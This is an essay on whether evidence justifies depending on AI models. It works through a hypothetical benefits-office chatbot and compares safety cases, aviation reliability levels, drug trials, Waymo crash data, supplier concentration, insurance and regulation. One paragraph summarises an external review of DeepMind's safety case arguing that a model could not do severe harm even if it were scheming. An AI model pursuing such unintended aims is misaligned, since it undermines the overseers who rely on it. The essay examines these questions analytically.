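How many staff the office needs depends on how long the model is unavailable. The office receives 200 questions each working day. If it has kept two caseworkers who can each answer 40 a day, a one-day outage leaves 120 claimants waiting, and the chatbot can answer them the next morning. A suspension as long as Fable 5's would cover 12 full working days and leave 1,440 people waiting. If the caseworkers were out of practice and each answered only 20 a day, the number would rise to 1,920, and people with urgent questions about rent might not be able to wait.

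Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. The office already has a reason to do something similar, because staff made fewer mistakes than the chatbot on questions about part-time earnings in the earlier comparison. Giving them those 100 questions a week would also keep them in practice on the hardest rules. An occasional morning without the chatbot would show how well they handle the other questions. That drill should also switch off any staff tools that use the same model, because caseworkers who look up regulations through it would lose access at the same time as claimants.

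### Concentration among suppliers

Financial regulators have studied this problem more than most because banks depend on each other and already share many technology suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the world's major economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that financial firms rely on a small number of companies for specialised chips, cloud computing and ready-trained models. It also warned that if many firms use similar models and data, they may make the same errors and lend, buy and sell in similar ways, which could make a market crash worse.

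In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside companies supplied a third of the firms' AI applications, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common suppliers made up 73% of those named for cloud computing and 44% of those named for models. These figures count company names, so they can understate concentration when two model developers rent space in the same data centre. They also don't measure how easily a bank could replace a supplier.

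Large suppliers may still be safer than small ones. A company that serves thousands of banks can afford better security and more spare equipment, so forcing banks to spread their business across more suppliers could reduce the number of failures that affect many banks at once but increase the total number of failures. That trade-off is difficult to assess without data on which firms depend on which suppliers. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board found that most authorities were at an early stage of collecting such data.

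European supervisors can directly oversee technology companies that they consider critical to the financial system. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none that mainly develops foundation models. A regulator that collects banks' backup plans can see whether many banks would switch to the same second supplier at once if the first failed, which no bank can learn from its own contracts.

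## Evidence that would justify greater dependence

A regulator that knows how many banks share a supplier must still decide how far any of them should depend on an AI model. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries face similar decisions. Many use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

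A safety case starts with a claim, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a statement that is either true or false. The case then presents evidence, such as test results, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. Careful writers also list known doubts, which engineers call defeaters because any of them could defeat the claim.

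### A safety case for the benefits assistant

"The assistant is safe" is too vague to test. Zhao recommends specifying one version of a service, its users, the failures that count and the period the claim covers. The benefits office might claim that from January to June, version 12 of its assistant will give wrong answers to fewer than 3% of claimants' questions about payment dates and forms, and promise to repay anyone who loses money because of a wrong answer. It chose 3% because its staff get about 5.6% of these questions wrong (50 of 900).

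The case might look like this, with invented test results.

| What the office has to show | Evidence | Known doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant answers only questions about payment dates and forms | A filter sent 990 of 1,000 test questions about part-time earnings to caseworkers | Claimants may ask about both subjects at once |
| It gets fewer than 3% of them wrong | Caseworkers found 36 errors in 1,800 replies | Caseworkers may have missed some errors |
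| It will do as well from January to June as it did in the test | The supplier has promised notice of changes, and staff will check 50 replies a week | The model, the rules or the questions may change |
| The office can repair the harm | It has a budget for repayments and a phone line for complaints | Claimants may not discover an error for months |

The 36 errors amount to 2% of the replies. The office can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 2.6%, which supports the claim that it is below 3%. But if the caseworkers noticed only 80% of the errors, that upper bound rises to about 3.3% and the claim is no longer supported. The office can settle this doubt by having other caseworkers mark the replies again. If they find nine more errors, the measured rate rises to 2.5%, and the office will have to test about four weeks of questions instead of two to show that the true rate is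 below 3%.

The filter's weakness is also measurable. At 100 earnings questions a week, about one a week would still reach the assistant, which would answer roughly 16 a year incorrectly.

The step from the test to the following six months is the weakest, because it depends on things the office doesn't control. Lee and colleagues point out that an organisation using someone else's model cannot freeze the system it tested. The office could write into the case that the claim lapses whenever the model, its instructions, its documents or the filter changes. The assistant would then go back to drafting replies for caseworkers until the office had tested it again. This works only if the office learns of the change, and a developer may not know about a fault in its own servers for weeks.

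### Claims that outrun their evidence

Professional safety cases have similar problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that a model could not do severe harm even if it had aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers found that the headline claim covered an unspecified model in an unspecified use, while the evidence came from particular versions in a loosely defined internal setting. They also found that several doubts remained unresolved and that some test results were listed directly under a claim with no explanation of why they supported it. The benefits office would likewise claim more than its evidence covered if it tested only questions about payment dates and then told claimants that its assistant was reliable.

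A safety case can be useful before there is enough evidence to release a system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The claim in the example is that someone could argue the agent is safe to use once the company had installed certain controls and collected the missing evidence, not that it is safe now. This helps managers decide whether to pay for the work.

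Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers usually start much later, when a model is ready for release, then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions its designers made during development, which the tests confirm. The same is true of the benefits assistant. By keeping earnings questions away from it, the office removes nearly all of the 30 errors a week it makes on them, before anyone tests how it handles the rest.

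A safety case can also fail completely. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the fleet had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed the hazard, a failure engineers call paper safety. An office that has already bought its chatbot and laid off its telephone staff would be under similar pressure to find nothing wrong.

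### Aviation

In aviation, how reliable a system must be depends on how much harm its failure would do. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B* (August 2024) sets out these reliability levels for large aircraft.

| Worst effect of the failure | Acceptable frequency per flight hour |
| --- | --- |
| Minor: some discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less, with no calculation required |
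| Major: distress and possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The strictest limit applies to each possible failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if all of an aircraft's systems together may cause no more than one accident in 10 million hours, and about 100 different failures could each be fatal, each failure may happen no more than once in a billion hours.

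The rule of three implies that nobody could test an aircraft long enough to confirm this directly. The FAA therefore also examines the design, and warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough. It normally rejects any design in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is. It treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. By that standard, two chatbots running on the same model would count as a single safeguard. Manufacturers must also remove hidden failures where practical, or shorten the time they can go unnoticed. This requirement would be especially useful for chatbots because their wrong answers look like right ones.

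The engineering standard IEC 61508 uses a similar scale for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. At the lowest level, the equipment may fail dangerously between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. At the highest level, the range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The benefits assistant's overall error rate of 4.8% would fall within the lowest level, but its 30% error rate on earnings questions would be too high for any level. The standard also governs how engineers design and check the equipment, so a low error rate alone would not qualify the assistant for a level.

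Aviation learns from small failures too. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes their names, and the FAA generally does not penalise people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Airlines, by contrast, have to report accidents. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a letter from five researchers to a US government agency, credits NASA's system with enormous gains in safety. It proposes an equivalent for AI agents, in which each report would identify the kind of failure, such as inconsistency or misplaced confidence.

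### Medicines

Drug companies test a new drug on larger groups of people in stages. They usually start with a few dozen volunteers, then move to perhaps a few hundred patients, and then to several hundred to several thousand, whom researchers compare with patients on a placebo or an existing treatment. A serious problem at any stage can stop the next one.

Testing continues after a drug is approved, because a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000 can fail to appear among 3,000 patients. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999, and millions of people took it. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

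### Automated driving

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

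Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost as far as the first of Kalra and Paddock's distances, but their calculation assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In one, in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, killing one person.

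Waymo's published comparison therefore uses more common outcomes. Its figures imply that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars had three. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are about 1,024 for human drivers and 183 for Waymo. These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. The reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. It was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another.

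Waymo took its crash figures for human drivers from police records in the same counties and adjusted them to match the areas where its cars drive most. It also added injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, an estimated 32% of all injury crashes. It made no such addition for serious crashes, which probably understates its advantage. The human drivers include drunk people and people in old cars, so the comparison tests whether Waymo's cars are safer than current traffic, not whether they are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

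#### Criticism of the comparison

Waymo did the analysis itself, but from crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. After the cars had driven 56.7 million miles, its researchers described the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Hawkins notes in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (2026) that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

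One gap is that Waymo lists the severity of a crash as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time. Only three serious crashes are on record, so three more would double the total but still leave a reduction of about 90%. The effect on deaths is less certain. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving cars, has long argued that companies need far more miles before they can claim to save lives.

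Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such incidents.

Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are safe enough before it releases new software. It then uses its crash record to check whether its earlier judgments were sound, not as proof that the cars are safe enough.

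### What carries over to general-purpose models

A benefits office can copy several of these practices. It can set stricter limits for errors that might make a claimant lose her home than for errors about a form, try the system with a few hundred claimants before using it for everyone, and publish the number of questions along with the number of errors, as Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive.

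General-purpose models lack the stable version and bounded task that helped vaccines and other technologies earn dependence. A product that changes can still build a record if someone controls the changes. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, needs approval to change a safety-critical system. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions of its software, but Waymo makes the changes and can test them first. An office that rents a model doesn't make the changes and can't test them before they take effect.

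A taxi's task is bounded because it only has to reach an address without hitting anything, and an observer can usually tell whether it did. By contrast, people discover some of a general-purpose model's abilities only after its developer has trained it. Lee and colleagues add that there is often no settled right answer to compare the model's output with. Evaluators then settle for showing that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces, even if nobody has tested what it replaces.

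An office can partly meet both conditions by limiting the assistant to questions about payment dates and forms and by paying for a version that the developer will leave unchanged for a fixed period. The developer cannot do this for the model as a whole, because it sells the same model for thousands of purposes. Evidence can therefore justify relying on a particular service long before it could justify relying on the underlying model in general.

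### Certificates for single recommendations

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate" for questions whose answers no one can mark as right or wrong. The certificate records how well a single recommendation holds up when the question is changed.

Suppose a claimant asks whether she should request a phone appointment or an office visit. The software first submits the same question to the model ten more times. It then rewords the question without changing its meaning, such as by swapping the order of the options. If the recommendation changes in either test, it gets the lowest grade, No Warrant. Next, the software makes the question more specific, perhaps by adding that the claimant is deaf. If the recommendation changes here, it gets Conditional Warrant, to show the claimant that the advice depends on her circumstances. Finally, the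 software changes the question to cover a broader or related group, such as people claiming a different benefit. A recommendation that changes only at this step gets Basic Warrant, and one that never changes gets Strong Warrant.

Vardi and Sedoc tested certificates on seven models' recommendations for 100 everyday and professional choices. The number of recommendations with No Warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for a small Llama model. The certificates also showed some misplaced confidence. Two models were 100% confident about whether a musician should sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat venue, but both changed their answers when asked again.

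For six of the seven models, higher grades correlated moderately with greater agreement among people who answered the same questions. In a separate test of 40 questions for which experts had set the correct grade in advance, the certificates matched that grade 30% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 25% expected from random grading.

A certificate, like any test that repeats a question, can miss a consistent error, so bad advice could earn Strong Warrant. The software can also try only a few variations and may miss the one that matters to a particular claimant. Certificates in the study took an average of about 31 queries, so certifying 1,000 replies a week would take about 31,000. Certificates would be more useful to the office for choices that depend on a claimant's circumstances, where a Conditional grade could prompt a caseworker to ask for details. The office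 should check payment dates and earnings limits against the rules.

### Staged release and outside checks

The Princeton researchers recommend that organisations set minimum reliability scores before using an AI agent outside isolated tests, and repeat the tests regularly because newer models are not always more reliable. The minimum should be higher when nobody reviews the agent's work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant to a caseworker but unacceptable if it changes payments on its own. The researchers also want agents' actions to be reversible, since people may still be able to undo a mistake they did not foresee.

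These proposals work only if someone is willing to stop a release. A supplier that tests its own product has a reason to set a low minimum, and an office that has promised savings has a reason to accept it. Outside evaluators can help if they see the real system and can publish what they find. Those who reviewed DeepMind's safety case found problems without running new tests, by comparing the claim with the evidence.

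Mandatory reporting would give evaluators more data, but punishing every admitted error would discourage people from reporting. Aviation avoids this by requiring reports of accidents and protecting people who volunteer near misses. A similar system for AI could require an office to report any error that stopped a claimant's payments and let caseworkers confidentially report faulty drafts they almost sent. Evaluators would still need usage figures to calculate a failure rate.

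### Requirements in law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making such evidence compulsory. It classes AI systems as high-risk when they serve as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, monitor the systems after sale and report serious incidents. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

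The EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and makes suppliers state it, but unlike the FAA, it sets no numerical limits. Suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure can generally assess their own compliance. The Act also treats deciding who is eligible for benefits as high-risk. A chatbot that only explains the rules probably falls outside that category, but a claimant who turns down a job because of a wrong explanation still loses money.

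In December 2025, agencies in the United States, Australia and other allied countries issued joint guidance on using AI in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, plan for the AI's failure and be able to run the plant without it. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance is not legally binding, but it is one of the clearest official statements so far against depending on AI.

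On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Illinois has put AI audits into law, which gives the public more assurance than a company's promise. However, an audit of a developer's procedures would not show how many claimants a particular office misleads. The auditor would also have to check the office's replies for accuracy.

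### Insurance

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate failure rates correctly, so their decisions are a useful check on developers' claims. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

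An exclusion does not prove that AI fails often, because insurers can cover frequent losses if they know the rate and the losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 offices each have a 1% chance of a €1 million claim in a year. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and more than 20 only about once in 600 years. If all the offices use one model and fail together, the average cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and €1 billion in one year out of 100. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon similarly told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a large loss at one company, but not thousands of losses from one developer's mistake.

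Other insurers do cover AI errors. In 2025, some at Lloyd's of London began offering policies through a company called Armilla, which assesses a model first and covers losses if it performs worse than expected. Such a policy resembles a versioned claim backed by money. Before closing its phone line, a benefits office could ask its supplier for one and take a refusal or a very high price into account.

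### The burden of proof

People who want proof before deployment often point to thalidomide. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug because the evidence of its safety did not satisfy her. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, but in comparatively few in the United States. A company that releases a product first and investigates later is testing it on the public, usually without their consent. Pedestrians do not consent to share the road with a robotaxi, and a claimant may not know that a model wrote the letter about her claim.

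Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. During the AIDS epidemic, patients with no effective treatment protested that they were dying while regulators waited for better evidence, and the United States created faster routes to drug approval. Kalra and David Groves made a similar argument about cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the scenarios they modelled, allowing self-driving cars on the road when they were only 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. In some scenarios, it saved hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

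That argument assumes someone knows the cars are 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated earlier that it would take billions of miles of driving to establish so small an improvement in the death rate. Nearly all of those miles would have to come from cars already in use, so neither side can get the evidence it wants without exposing people to risk.

The cost of waiting also depends on the type of question. On the earlier figures, claimants gain €7,920 a week if they believe the assistant's replies about payment dates and forms, compared with ignoring them, so a 30-week test would cost them about €238,000. They lose €14,300 a week if they believe its replies about part-time earnings, so the same delay would save them €429,000. It would therefore be a mistake to apply one rule, whether to rely or to wait, to all of the assistant's replies.

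Deployment and testing can sometimes happen together. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial randomly assigned hospital patients with Covid-19 to different treatments, many of which doctors were already trying without good evidence. Within about three months, the trial showed that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third and that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors in many countries were prescribing, did not help. An office could likewise give the assistant to a random half of claimants and compare the two groups' results, which would produce evidence that a full launch would not.

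### Dependence that people can monitor and reverse

A middle position is that dependence should grow only as fast as people can monitor and reverse it. Samani and Atkeson recommend a version of this for robots and other systems that use language models, in which people adjust their reliance as evidence accumulates. They list several ways to do this besides switching the model on or off. The benefits office could check more replies, limit the assistant to fewer subjects, or stop using a document it has already written.

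The rule works reasonably well for one office and routine questions. Suppose a faulty update raises the error rate on 900 such questions a week from 2% to 10%. The office checks 50 random replies a week and investigates if it finds four or more errors. It then has about a 75% chance of noticing the fault each week and gets roughly one false alarm a year. Each week of delay adds 72 wrong replies and costs claimants €3,600, which the office could afford to repay.

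Monitoring limits the harm from a faulty update less well as more offices use the same assistant. If 100 offices pool their checks, they will probably notice the fault on the first day, but by the end of that day it will have produced 1,440 extra wrong replies. To keep the number to 72, they would have to find and stop the fault in about 24 minutes, which faster monitoring alone is unlikely to achieve. The offices would do better to have five of them try each update for two weeks before the other 95 accept it. The developer would have to be willing to keep the old version running during that time.

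Monitoring also has to measure the model's output before it is corrected. In the block-rearranging experiment that Samani and Atkeson discuss, 40% of GPT-4's first plans were valid. After a checking program sent the faulty ones back for revision, 88% were valid. Someone who looked only at the final plans would have greatly overestimated the model. Similarly, an office that counts errors only in the letters its caseworkers send, after they have corrected the model's drafts, could overestimate the model and remove the caseworkers.

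Samani and Atkeson point out that reliance can be reversed only if there is something else to rely on. The office should therefore include the cost of keeping its staff in practice in the price of the assistant, because otherwise the assistant will look cheapest just as it becomes hardest to withdraw.

The rule also fails where the harm comes late or cannot be undone. A claimant who relies on a wrong earnings limit may not learn of the error until her annual review. By then, every claimant with the same question may have built up a debt. Weekly checks could catch the error sooner, but only if the checkers know the correct limit. If she has lost her flat, the office can repay the money but may not be able to get the flat back. For decisions like these, the office needs strong evidence before any claimant relies on the assistant, and a caseworker should answer until it has that evidence.
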